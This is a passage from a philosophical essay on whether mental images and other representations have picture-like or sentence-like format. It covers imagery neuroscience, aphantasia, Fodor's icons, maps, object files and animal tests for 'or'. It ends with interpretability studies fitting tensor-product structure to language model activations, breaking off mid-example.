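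Other laboratories found no activity in area 17 during imagery. Kosslyn (2005), in *Mental Images and the Brain*, attributes part of the conflict to what each laboratory compared imagery with. In a 1995 experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to imagine drawings of objects at three sizes, from 0.25 to 16 degrees of visual angle. Blood flow in area 17 was higher during imagery than when people only listened to similar phrases, and where it increased depended on the size of the image. But blood flow during imagery was no higher than when people rested in the dark, because area 17 was more active during rest than during listening.

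This did not explain every failure, because one group used a listening task for comparison and still found no activity in area 17 when people imagined a figure made of blocks pointing in different directions. After reviewing more than 50 studies, Kosslyn and a colleague concluded that early visual areas tend to be active when a task needs fine details of shape, and inactive when it needs only spatial relations. Kosslyn thinks that spatial images may instead depend on the parietal lobes, towards the top of the brain, where a map represents each object by a single point. Someone might therefore imagine that a cup is to the left of a book without picturing the shape of either, and a single imagined scene might involve more than one format.

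### Whether imagining depends on this activity

In *The role of area 17 in visual imagery* (1999), Kosslyn and colleagues tested whether the activity in area 17 is only a side effect of imagining. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses through the scalp briefly disrupt the cells underneath. Participants compared sets of stripes, for example by length, either while looking at them or from a mental image. They did worse after stimulation over area 17 than after a sham treatment, and the impairment was about as large for imagery as for perception.

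This is good evidence that area 17, or tissue close to it, contributes to some imagery. It is weaker evidence about format, since disrupting an area would impair the task whether the area held a map or a list.

A patient studied by Martha Farah and colleagues in 1992 provides more specific evidence. Surgeons had removed one of her occipital lobes, at the back of the brain. Each lobe mainly handles the left or the right half of the visual field. Afterwards, her mental images were about half as wide as before, but just as tall. Pylyshyn replies that she had almost a year to learn what the world looked like with half her vision gone, and may have simulated that when asked to imagine things. That is possible, but it does not explain the magnetic stimulation result, because those participants did the task immediately after the stimulation and had no time to learn how things now looked.

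### Is a layout in the cortex a picture?

Pylyshyn argued in 2002, and again in an exchange with Kosslyn in 2003, that a spatial layout in the cortex does not show that thought uses the layout as a picture. One of his objections was that if small details take longer to find in a small image because they are cramped on an inner display, larger images should activate a larger region of cortex. The scans in the 1995 experiment showed only that larger images activated a different region.

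This objection is partly right, because PET did not measure the extent of the image on the cortex. But on a map whose centre is at the back, the outline of a larger object falls further forward, so a mapped image would produce a shift in that direction. *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex reveals tight topographic correspondence* (2019) later recovered the shapes of imagined letters from activity in early visual cortex, which would be hard to do if imagining a letter merely activated a "small" or a "large" region.

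Pylyshyn also listed ways in which images do not behave like displays on the cortex:

- The map in area 17 is flat, but people scan and rotate images in depth just as they do in the plane.
- An afterimage looks larger against a more distant wall, while a mental image projected onto the wall does not change size.
- People can read a grid of nine letters along any diagonal when it is in front of them, but some diagonals are very hard to read from a mental image.

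Kosslyn's side answered that the map is only one part of a larger system in which other areas add depth, that images fade quickly, and that an image that starts from memory need not affect the earliest stages of vision as light does. Pylyshyn complained that such additions could reconcile the theory with any result. He had a point about the method, since picture theorists welcomed some low-level similarities between imagery and vision but set aside some low-level differences. Still, it is reasonable to expect a representation to behave differently when it comes from memory.

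His more general objection is that a perfect copy of the imagined scene on the cortex would explain nothing by itself. People have known for centuries that an image forms on the retina, but that did not explain how vision works. The best answer is evidence about how the rest of the brain uses the map. When surgeons electrically stimulate neighbouring sites in the visual cortex, patients see flashes at neighbouring places, so later processes evidently treat a location on the cortex as a location in view. That makes the map iconic in perception. It is less certain that later processes use the map the same way when the activity comes from memory, but it would be odd if they treated the same cells differently.

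### Patients who lose one ability and keep the other

Some patients with damage to a parietal lobe ignore one side of space, and often the same side of scenes they imagine. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Visual Cognitive Neuroscience* notes that brain damage can also impair imagery but spare perception, or the reverse. Pylyshyn emphasises patients with cortical blindness, who cannot see because of damage to the visual cortex but can still imagine.

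These patients do not refute the idea of a shared format. A printer and a scanner can use the same file format, and either can break while the other keeps working. Kosslyn makes a similar point about patients who cannot organise visual input but can still call up what they stored earlier. Cortical blindness is a greater problem for his claim that area 17 holds the image. Pylyshyn concedes that patients with cortical blindness may have some working visual cortex left. If they have none, at least some imagery does not need area 17.

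Blind people also produce many of the standard results on scanning and rotation, so these results cannot depend on specifically visual images. Pylyshyn suggests that the tasks measure a general spatial ability. This fits Kosslyn's distinction between spatial images and images of shape, and it fits two patients described in 1985. One, with parietal damage, could imagine objects and faces but not directions, while the other, with temporal lobe damage, could imagine directions but not objects.

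### Decoding imagined paintings

Brain scanners later let researchers test which features of an image the brain represents. *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications* (Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that Naselaris and others published the same year. The researchers used a model of how small regions of visual cortex respond to lines of a given orientation and fineness at a given place in view. They recorded brain activity while people imagined works of art, then searched for the picture whose predicted activity matched best. They could identify the imagined work among thousands of other images, and even among other works by the same artist. Their accuracy was far better than chance, though lower than when people looked at the pictures.

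The result is hard to explain if an imagined painting is only a description such as "a woman by a window", which could fit many paintings. The activity carried information about where lines were and how they were oriented. Pearson and colleagues, who included Kosslyn, concluded that such findings had effectively ended the imagery debate. That conclusion is too strong, because a detailed enough description could also specify lines and their positions. But the same model worked for seeing and imagining, so anyone who holds that images are descriptions has to say the same of early vision, which is less plausible because early visual areas are laid out as maps of the visual field.

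The match is also incomplete. *Perception and memory have distinct spatial tuning properties in human visual cortex* (2022) found that remembering a picture activates the maps more weakly than seeing it does. Spatial precision changed threefold from early to late visual areas during perception, but stayed about the same during memory. A simple simulation reproduced this difference in precision when the signal ran backwards, from late areas to early ones. We would expect this if the brain redraws an image from a coarser code, since redrawing cannot restore lost detail. This account may also help explain Dennett's tiger. Pearson and colleagues remark that we can be sure we are imagining a zebra without being able to imagine its individual stripes.

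### Single neurons in seeing and imagining

A scanner measures blood flow to many thousands of cells at once, so seeing and imagining could activate the same place in a scan while using separate cells. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, Wadia and colleagues (2026) recorded single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. The participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. The paper appeared in *Science* on 9 April 2026, according to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026).

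The researchers first worked out how these neurons represent objects that people see. They put pictures through an artificial neural network trained to classify objects, and used its activations to give each object a position in a space of 50 dimensions. A neuron's response depends on how far the object lies along that neuron's preferred direction, or axis. If *x* is the object's position and *w* the preferred direction, then roughly

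*response = a + b(w · x)*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for that neuron.

In a space of only two dimensions, let *w* be (0.6, 0.8). An object at (3, 1) gives *w · x* = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and an object at (1, 2.5) gives 0.6 + 2 = 2.6, so researchers cannot tell the two objects apart from this neuron's response alone. They can use another neuron with a different axis to separate the two objects, and with enough neurons they can work out where an object lies.

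Wadia and colleagues recorded 714 neurons in 16 patients. Of these, 456 responded selectively to visual categories, and 367 of those followed the axis rule. Six patients also imagined objects they had seen. Of the 107 axis-tuned neurons recorded during this task, 43 (about 40%) became active again, and their responses followed the same axes. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from these responses.

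In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out that 40% is probably a lower limit, because the recordings are noisy. They also report that a visual code explained the activity better than a semantic one, which would group objects by meaning. I would not treat this contrast as sharp, because the network that supplied the visual features was trained to sort pictures into categories.

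The recordings are strong evidence that seeing and imagining share a code, but that code is neither a picture nor a sentence in any ordinary sense. In Kosslyn's own theory, this part of the brain stores shapes in a compressed code rather than depicting them, and the brain unpacks that code into a layout in early visual cortex. The axis code fits that description, because no neuron stands for a part of the object. No neuron works like a word either. The code is closer to Churchland's space of points, in which similar things lie close together.

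### People without mental images

Some people say they cannot form mental images at all. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015. *The prevalence of aphantasia (imagery weakness) in the general population* (Dance, Ipser and Simner, 2022) found that 0.8% of people reported no visual imagery and another 3.1% reported only dim or vague imagery.

People with aphantasia can do tasks that seem to need mental images. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) tested them on mental rotation in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia linked to differences in cognitive strategies*. Participants with aphantasia took longer than others but made fewer mistakes. Their response times still rose steadily with the angle between the objects, although they tended to use analytic strategies where others imagined turning the whole object. This supports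 Anderson's warning, because the pattern that once seemed to show people rotating an image also occurs in people who report having no mental images.

In *Quantifying aphantasia through drawing* (2021), Bainbridge and colleagues asked people with and without aphantasia to draw scenes from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they placed the objects as accurately as the others did. This fits the idea that the mind represents spatial layout and visual appearance separately.

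Fleming and Dijkstra describe two possible explanations of aphantasia. The brain may reactivate the usual visual code while later regions fail to access it, so that the person has an image but is not aware of it. Or the code itself may differ. *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the code differs. The researchers could tell from activity in area 17 what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. But a decoder trained on activity recorded while these people were seeing things did not work when they tried to imagine them, although it did for people with ordinary imagery.

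This counts against the simplest version of the unconscious-image explanation, in which the visual cortex is entirely normal. But it does not show that people with aphantasia think in sentences instead, because their code could be a weaker or rearranged version of the usual one, and different people may lack imagery for different reasons.

### What a shared code implies for logical form

Sellars held that imagination constructs image-models in the same way in perception, dreams and daydreams, so his account would lead us to expect a shared code. The recordings do not test his more distinctive claim that we imagine the unseen parts of what we see. An experimenter could look for evidence of this by checking whether seeing a whole apple activates neurons that respond to its white flesh.

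Fodor can accept much of this too, since he never denied that people have images. The patients imagined a particular object because someone had asked them to, so something besides the visual code had to specify what to imagine. That is compatible with Fodor's view that images work under descriptions, though it does not show that the descriptions are inner sentences. The findings are harder to reconcile with Pylyshyn's provisional hypothesis that imagining uses the same format as reasoning in general. Pylyshyn could still reply that vision itself uses symbols, in which case a code shared by vision and imagery would not settle the dispute about format.

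Sellars's list of categories includes actuality, which he counted as a feature of thoughts, not of image-models. A result from Wadia and colleagues comes close to this category, since they could tell from a small number of neurons whether a patient was seeing an object or imagining it. Fleming and Dijkstra note that nobody knows what drives this difference. It might be only a difference in signal strength, which other parts of the brain could use as a sign that something is really there, but a strong signal is not itself a thought that the object exists.

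These experiments provide even less evidence about "not", "or" and "all", because people imagined letters, stripes, paintings and single objects. A better test would compare imagining a bare table with imagining the same table as having no cup on it. Sellars and Fodor would both expect that the visual activity could be the same in both cases, and that the difference between the two thoughts would show up elsewhere in the brain.

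## Since 2007: sharper accounts of picture-like and sentence-like formats

To classify codes like the one found in the brain recordings, we need definitions of the two formats that do not depend on what pictures and sentences look like. Fodor proposed one for pictures in "The Revenge of the Given" (2007), and others have since distinguished the formats in different ways.

### Parts without constituents

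The title of Fodor's paper refers to the Given, which Sellars had called a myth. Fodor argued that early perception does supply representations that involve no concepts, and that these are iconic. He defined iconic representations by his Picture Principle: every part of a picture of something is a picture of a part of that thing.

Fodor added that an icon has no *canonical decomposition*, meaning no one correct way to divide it (Balog 2009, *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*). In his terms, it has parts but no constituents. The sentence "Judas is an apostle" divides correctly into a name and a predicate. Cutting it into "Judas is an ap" and "ostle" doesn't help explain its meaning. But we can cut Leonardo's *Last Supper* along any line, and each piece will show part of the scene.

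The principle fits a photo of a giraffe quite well, since however we tear the photo, each piece shows some of the giraffe or its surroundings. But a digital photo does have a privileged division, into pixels that each have a single colour. Balog raises the further difficulty that a patch of paint shows Judas's eyes only because of the paint around it, and the same patch might show markings on a snake in another painting. Fodor held that pictures are compositional, like sentences, but a word, unlike the patch, contributes much the same meaning wherever it occurs.

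A map fits less well because it has privileged pieces, namely its symbols and names. Half of a map of Illinois covers half of Illinois, but half of a church symbol doesn't represent half a church, and "Chic" doesn't name half of Chicago.

A bar chart of monthly rainfall is an even harder case. Only the height of each bar has a meaning, so the left half of January's bar doesn't represent the first half of January or half the rain. Yet Fodor's example of an icon that is not a picture was a graph of how a property is distributed in a population. If the graph is a smooth curve, every vertical slice represents a slice of the population, but horizontal slices do not. So the principle needs to specify which parts count, and Fodor did not do this for graphs, let alone for events in the brain.

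### One semantics for pictures and words

Greenberg avoids the problem by looking at the rules that connect signs with contents. Under the iconic rule for his water dial, a single formula covers every setting:

*gallons = angle ÷ 45*

The symbolic rule needs a separate entry for each of the five signs, such as "45 degrees means two gallons". Greenberg notes that the iconic rule instead has one clause for all signs, and that it calculates the content from the sign's form, in this case its angle, while each symbolic entry only pairs a sign with a content. Intermediate cases are possible, such as a rule that uses one formula for small angles and another for large ones.

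The dial fails Fodor's test because half the pointer does not stand for half the water. Greenberg still counts it as iconic, which seems right because people can easily extend its rule.

He also applies the distinction separately to basic signs and to their arrangement, which is how a seating chart can be mixed. Here is how Fodor's and Greenberg's tests classify some examples (the bar chart is not one of Greenberg's own):

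| | Does every part represent a part? | Is there a privileged division? | Basic signs | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph | nearly | only if digital | iconic | iconic |
| Seating chart | no | names | symbolic | iconic |
| Bar chart | no | bars | iconic heights, symbolic labels | partly iconic |
| Sentence | no | words | symbolic | symbolic |

Greenberg's account has the advantage of not treating mixed representations as failures. It also suggests that whether a system is iconic is separate from whether it has logical operators, because a system with an iconic arrangement could include another symbol meaning "not".

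### Whether an icon can pick out objects

Fodor also concluded from icons' lack of constituents that they do not divide a scene into individual things. A photo may show three giraffes on a plain, but it equally shows one family of giraffes, or an odd number of Granny's favourite creatures. The phrase "three giraffes" specifies what to count because it includes the concept *giraffe*, whereas a camera can take the photo without having any concepts.

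Fodor's evidence that the mind contains icons relied on what psychologists call the item effect. If you have a list of the members of a philosophy department with their hair colours, it takes longer to find out whether anyone has red hair as the list grows. With a group photo, you could use a filter that passes only reddish light, and the answer would come equally fast for five people or 25.

Experiments by the vision scientist Béla Julesz seemed to show perception working like the filter. He showed each eye a pattern of random dots. The patterns were identical except that some dots in one were slightly displaced, and people saw those dots as a patch floating in front of the rest. They saw the patch at once even with thousands of dots, and adding dots did not make it harder to see. Fodor suggested that the visual system superimposes two icons and finds where they do not line up.

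Balog accepts that this is evidence for information without concepts, but not that the states carrying it are icons. They might be neither icons nor sentences, and it is unclear whether they can misrepresent anything, which Fodor required of a representation. A difficulty like Anderson's also arises, because a system that checks every entry in a list at the same time would show no item effect either. The dots are therefore better evidence about how vision processes information than about the format of that information.

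Even if Fodor was right about icons, they are not a close match for Sellars's image-models. Fodor confined icons to stages of perception before awareness, roughly where Sellars put sensations, while an image-model is part of conscious experience. Balog sees no good reason for confining icons this way. Fodor argued that conscious perception involves inference and so must involve concepts. But he already needed some way for an icon to cause a belief with matching content, and one icon could presumably cause another in a similar way.

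The claim about individual objects also creates a problem for anyone who thinks that perception as a whole is iconic, because people evidently see separate things. Raftopoulos (2020) takes up this problem in *Object individuation by iconic content*. Tyler Burge and Ned Block, who also defend an iconic view of perception, reject Fodor's conclusion.

Burge holds that a perceptual state is structured like the phrase "that round red thing". Something in the state picks out an object and something characterises it, but the two do not form a statement about the object, so the state is not propositional. Sellars gave almost the same structure to intuitions such as "this red pyramid", but his intuitions contain concepts, while Burge attributes perceptual states to many animals that he thinks have none. If Burge is right, a single iconic state can both refer to an object and characterise it, without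 a separate thought.

Block uses apparent motion to defend a similar view. When two nearby shapes flash alternately, people see one shape moving between them. If the shapes differ in size, the moving one seems to grow and shrink smoothly. The further apart the shapes are, the longer the interval between flashes must be for people to see motion, as if the shape needed more time to cover the distance. Block calls this analog mirroring because relations among the perceptual states vary by degrees along with relations in the world.

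He adds a case that bears on Fodor's claim. When a black bar looks like part of a squarish shape, people see only movement from one place to the other, but when the bar protrudes and the whole looks like an object, they also see it rotate. So vision seems to treat something as an object while representing its motion in an analog way. The argument resembles the one from mental scanning, but it is less vulnerable to the tacit knowledge objection because people don't decide how to see the flashes.

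### What maps can and cannot express

Elisabeth Camp argued in "Thinking with Maps" (2007) that an animal or person could think in maps. Maps are systematic because they combine a stock of symbols according to rules, but those rules are spatial and do not join subjects with predicates. Camp's example matters because Fodor had often treated combinatorial structure as a sign of inner sentences.

Michael Rescorla, in "Predication and Cartographic Representation" (2009), gave a reason to think that placing a symbol on a map is not predication. If a map marks some places with a tree symbol, readers take the unmarked places to have no trees. The sentence "There is a tree by the church" does not imply that there is no tree by the bridge.

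So maps can contradict each other without any sign for "not". If one map has a tree symbol by the bridge and another leaves that spot blank, they cannot both be accurate. But blank spots raise the same problem as missing marks on the deer's inner map, so the map-maker needs another marking for unsurveyed land. A language avoids this problem because its speakers can say that there is a tree, say that there isn't, or not mention it.

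Camp thought that map-makers could add conventions for some negations and alternatives, but that it would still be hard to map information that has no particular location, such as "Every village with a church has a pub." A map of all the villages might show a pub in each one that has a church, but it doesn't express a rule that would also cover villages nobody has found yet.

In another 2009 paper, "Cognitive Maps and the Language of Thought", Rescorla argued that a system can reason well without any of these additions. Some robots assign probabilities to different maps of their surroundings and revise those probabilities as new sensor readings come in. Such a robot can be unsure whether the door is on the left or the right without having a symbol for "or", because its uncertainty is just the way it divides probability between two maps. The robot does more than Sellars's deer, which only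 adds and removes marks.

### Adding "not" to a picture

Suppose a red bar across a framed drawing means that the scene does not exist. Any barred drawing is then correct if and only if the original is not, and a second bar cancels the first. The bar thus turns any picture into its denial, which Sainsbury said was impossible. He can answer, I think correctly, that the result is no longer simply a picture, since the bar depicts nothing. In Greenberg's semantics, drawings with such bars would form an iconic system with one symbolic item added.

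Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) point out in *The best game in town* that the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" depends only on the operators. It would work just as well if A and B were maps, so pictures or maps could serve as premises in a system that treats each as a unit.

The bar, however, negates the drawing only as a whole. A barred drawing of a red cup to the left of a book is correct if the cup is blue, if it is on the right, or if there is no cup. To deny only the colour, we would need a separate mark for red. Quantifiers also require separate marks. The inference from "Everything on the table is left of the book" and "The cup is on the table" to "The cup is left of the book" depends on parts that the statements share, and an operation that treats each picture as a unit cannot use those parts.

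These limits also help clarify the claim that pictures have propositional content, in the sense of a set of possible worlds. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck asks what reason we could have to attribute structured contents to any state. We attribute structure to beliefs because it helps explain patterns such as the systematicity of thought. There are enough numbers to label each belief with a different one, but relations among the numbers would not explain relations among the beliefs.

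By this standard, a picture's set of possible worlds specifies when the picture is accurate, but explains little about what anyone can do with it. Heck suggests that whether perception and belief have different kinds of content ultimately depends on what kinds of representation they involve. Critics say this confuses a state with its content. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, defends Heck and Fodor by denying that a state and its content are independent. The drawing and the sentence about the cup suggest some independence, but Heck's point holds for structured contents if we attribute the structure to explain what a thinker can do.

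### Six properties of a language-like format

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn had treated structured representation as the mark of a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that is too broad, because they accept that icons and maps have structure too. They list six more specific properties:

1. **Discrete constituents.** We can delete "pink" from "That is a pink square object" without deleting anything else. In a picture of a pink square, the same region shows both the colour and the shape.
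2. **Role-filler independence.** "John" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it.
3. **Predicate–argument structure.** A predicate applies to a subject to form something true or false, and this division exists in the representation itself.
4. **Logical operators.** The system has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
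5. **Inferential promiscuity.** The system can use the representation in many inferences, automatically and without the help of a public language.
6. **Abstract content.** A symbol can represent a bottle without representing any particular shape or colour.

A format can have some of these properties without the others. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the properties will tend to occur together, and treat such clusters as evidence for a language of thought.

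Only the requirement for logical operators directly concerns "not" and "or". The requirement for predicate–argument structure is close to one for propositional form, but stricter. Sellars's Jumblese would fail it because Jumblese has no separate predicates.

The philosophers Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery object in a reply that other formats can have these properties too, and that neural networks already combine several of them. If so, we cannot conclude that a format is language-like just because it has these properties. They also object that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not explain when two constituents count as the same. This matters because tensor products are said to lack role-filler independence on the grounds that they do not preserve the original elements. In the example of the cat and the dog, the elements could be recovered even though they were not present. Whether that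 is enough for role-filler independence depends on the sort of identity we require.

### Object files

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues draw much of their evidence from *object files*, temporary records that the visual system uses to follow things as they move. In one kind of experiment, a picture of an apple appears briefly in one of two boxes, which then move. When the word "apple" later appears in one of the boxes, people respond faster if that box held the picture. The record therefore seems to store the category *apple* and not just a shape. Related experiments found no such advantage for words that people merely associate, such as "bread" and "butter".

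People also lose stored features one at a time. They may forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, or remember which book they saw but not whether it was open. Sometimes they attribute a feature of one object to another. They can even keep following an object after forgetting all its features. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues would expect the features to fade together if an object file were like a small photo. They conclude instead that it has one constituent for the object and others for its features.

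They also argue that object files have a grammar. The sentences "That spherical object is red" and "That red object is spherical" mention the same two features, but in each, one feature helps to pick out the object and the other characterises it. Object files seem to make a similar distinction. When something passes behind a screen and comes out where people expect, they see it as the same object even if its colour has changed. The file stored the colour, but the colour did not help to pick out the object.

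This is the difference between Sellars's intuition "this red pyramid" and the judgement "This pyramid is red". If the argument works, vision already contains something with the form of a judgement. But the difference might be in use rather than grammar. A phone can track a car by its signal and also display the car's colour, and nobody would infer that the phone contains a subject and a predicate. The evidence would be stronger if the same feature could switch between the two positions. Colour sometimes guides tracking, so an experiment to test this may be possible.

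Experiments on relations between objects support a weaker conclusion. People searching for a picture of a phone in a cup were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. Vision therefore seems to represent containment separately from the objects involved, whereas no mark in the grid drawing stands for *left of*. The result is some evidence for role-filler independence, but not for "S is P".

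Block accepts that visual working memory is partly discursive, but not that perception is. He cites evidence that the two work differently. A disc looks lower in contrast when a matching ring surrounds it, but this effect disappears if people see the disc and the ring one after the other and have to hold the first in memory. Block thinks that working memory keeps remnants of icons in a "discursive envelope". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that the same files people keep in working memory also produce apparent motion and let people follow moving objects, and that both are plainly cases of seeing.

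Both sides could be partly right, because an object file might hold a small icon of an object's shape alongside a separate label for its category. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has studied whether object files can contain logical operators. So object files, their best case in perception, are evidence for propositional form but not for logical form.

### Two pairs of cups

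Researchers look for logical operators in animals and young children. In the simplest experiment, someone hides a reward in one of two cups, then shows that one cup is empty. Many animals choose the other cup, but like Sellars's deer at the flooded crossing, they can do so without logic, just by no longer considering the empty cup.

The psychologists Shanti Mody and Susan Carey therefore used four cups in 2016. A child knows that there is one sticker in cup A or B, and another in C or D. The experimenter then shows that A is empty. A child who only stops considering A has three cups left and no reason to prefer B. A child who reasons "A or B, and not A, so B" will choose B.

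Children aged two and a half failed this test, while three- and five-year-olds did better than chance. In a modified version where chance was 33%, an African grey parrot named Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that some animals have "not" and "or".

Carey replies that later studies show something else. At two and a half, children choose the certain cup half the time, and so do most three-year-olds. We would expect this if they imagine the second sticker in one particular cup, say C, treat that as equally certain, and then choose between B and C at random. Chimpanzees show the same pattern. Carey also notes that infants fail with only two cups at 15 months but succeed at 17 months, by which age children learning some languages already understand words for "no".

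Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that hidden stickers place heavy demands on memory. When another study used transparent gumball machines, three-year-olds chose correctly about 90% of the time. And Carey's explanation does not fit Griffin. The dispute about young children remains open, but I doubt that even perfect scores would establish logical form. A child or parrot could imagine every possible arrangement and delete those that no longer fit:

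```
Before:      A and C    A and D    B and C    B and D
A is empty:                        B and C    B and D
```

Cup B has a reward in both remaining arrangements, while C and D each have a reward in only one. B is therefore the certain choice, and the reasoning is valid without a symbol for "or" or "not". In another reply, the psychologist Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti makes the general point that a thinker can represent alternatives as a collection of models, but that such a collection isn't a single representation to which "not" could apply.

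Each extra pair of cups doubles the number of arrangements to imagine, so ten pairs would require 1,024 arrangements, while a system with "or" would need only ten statements. Someone who handled many pairs easily would probably not be imagining every arrangement, though they could still be using a separate small set of models for each pair. A better test would be whether they can apply "not" to new contents, including ones that already contain "or".

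The evidence for operators is better in adults. In an experiment by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2016), people learned invented words from examples, such as a word for the tallest object that is either blue or green. Computer models with built-in symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if" matched people's learning better than models that relied on similarity, and models that also had quantifiers matched it better still. Sellars would have expected this, because these adults could already speak.

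### How Sellars's claim fares

Sellars held that an image-model has a structure but no logical structure. Maps and collections of models show that representations can have one without the other, and that such representations can do more than he suggested. They combine reusable parts by rules, can conflict with one another, and can support valid inferences, all without a part that means "not" or "or". Systematicity and combinatorial structure in a rat or a machine are therefore poor evidence that its representations have logical form.

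The red bar qualifies his claim that an image can't serve as a premise. An image could serve as one in a system that applies operators to whole images, although the logical form would belong to the combination of operator and image, not to the image itself. People may think this way when they picture two routes and reject one.

Sellars's claim that images lack categorial form is less secure, because one of the categories corresponds to "S is P". If Burge is right, iconic states can refer and characterise, which is at least part of what that form does. If Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right, an infant's visual system even has separate subjects and predicates. Sellars could classify object files as simple thoughts and keep his claim about images. But he would have to accept that some thoughts with this grammar come before language, and that a creature can have separate subjects and predicates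 without having "not" and "all".

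## 2019–2026: the search for sentence-like structure in trained networks

Psychologists have to infer the format of an object file from how people respond. In an artificial network, researchers can read every number in an activation vector, change some of the numbers and run the network again. Since 2019 they have used this access to look in learned representations for constituents like those Smolensky designed by hand in his tensor products.

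A formula with constituents might fit a network's vectors even if the network doesn't use that structure. If the network does use it, changing one constituent should change the output predictably. Logical form also requires some part of the representation to work as "not" or "all" in inferences to new cases.

### Why adding concepts is not enough

Much research on the inner workings of language models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network has a vector for each concept, and its activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts that are present. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, a network's vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and its vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), so its vector for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

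If the hypothesis holds, each concept shifts the activation vector in its own direction, so a simple probe can detect the concept by measuring how far the vector extends in that direction. Researchers can also strengthen a concept. When one group amplified a component for the Golden Gate Bridge, the language model kept mentioning the bridge.

But as the example of the cat and the dog showed, a sum does not record who chases whom. It also would not distinguish "If P, then Q" from "If Q, then P". Language models respond differently to such pairs, so their vectors must contain more than a sum of words. We could save the hypothesis by adding separate concepts for *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to a similar proposal in 1988. McCoy and colleagues also doubt it, because a model would have to learn an independent vector for every word in every position.

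### How DISCOVER works

In 2019, McCoy and others introduced DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"), a method they first applied to small networks. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended it to large language models.

Their simplest example is a network that reverses lists of letters. One part of it, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector, and another part, the decoder, turns that vector into the reversed list. The method has three steps:

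1. The researchers choose a set of roles. For instance, a letter's role might be its position counted from both ends of the list.
2. They fit a formula to the encoder's vectors. The formula has a vector *f* for each letter and a vector *r* for each role, and it approximates the encoder's output as *W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b*. Here *W* resizes and reshapes the sum of tensor products, and *b* shifts the result.
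3. They give the decoder the formula's vectors in place of the encoder's, and count how often it still produces the whole correct answer.

The decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks when positions were counted from both ends. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start at the end of the list. The formula also worked poorly when every letter had the same role, because it then recorded which letters were present but not their order.

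A scheme that defined a letter's role by the letters on either side of it had 729 roles but fitted worse than the scheme with 21. The formula that ignored order did reasonably well for networks that sorted letters into alphabetical order, so networks seem to rely on order mainly when the task requires it.

DISCOVER describes a network's vectors but not how the network makes them, which may not involve multiplying anything by a role vector. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a feather without explaining how it grows. As with Sellars's recipes, the form of a product is a separate question from the form of the process that makes it.

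### Seven language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are mostly words and punctuation marks, and each of its layers produces a vector for every token. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop's vector, because it is the first that can carry information about the whole sentence. They studied seven models that anyone can download: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

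A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone, made no mistakes with simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually got more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of the complex sentences exactly right.

When the formula supplied the vectors, the decoder still made no mistakes with simple sentences and did about as well as before with lists. It did better with complex sentences, where accuracy for the middle layer of GPT-OSS rose from 71% with the model's own vectors to 96% with the formula's.

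The best roles for complex sentences were positions in the word order rather than grammatical positions such as the subject of the main clause. This was true even when the decoder had to produce a diagram of the sentence's grammar. The vector for the full stop therefore seems to contain something like an ordered list of words, which has constituents but no subject or predicate.

These results show that the formula fits, but not that the language models use the structure, because the decoder that read the vectors was not part of the models.

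### Replacing the vectors in a working model

To test whether a language model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They replaced the model's vectors for each problem's tokens at all 25 layers, then let the model itself produce the answer.

This time the best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in list x". The formula also worked best when each token's vector included bindings for the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" also represents the spy as the subject. With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

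The researchers then edited single constituents. Suppose GPT-OSS reads "The clever doctor helped the lawyer." To move "clever" to the lawyer, they change its vectors like this:

*new = old − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)*

They make matching changes to the vectors of the other tokens that represent "clever". GPT-OSS then behaves as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer." If asked to make the sentence passive, it should write "The clever lawyer was helped by the doctor."

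McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, which worked 90.3% of the time on average. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time and moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8%, although moving a clause required many changes and sometimes made a verb plural.

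These edits might only have changed a word's place in a queue. To check, the researchers compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
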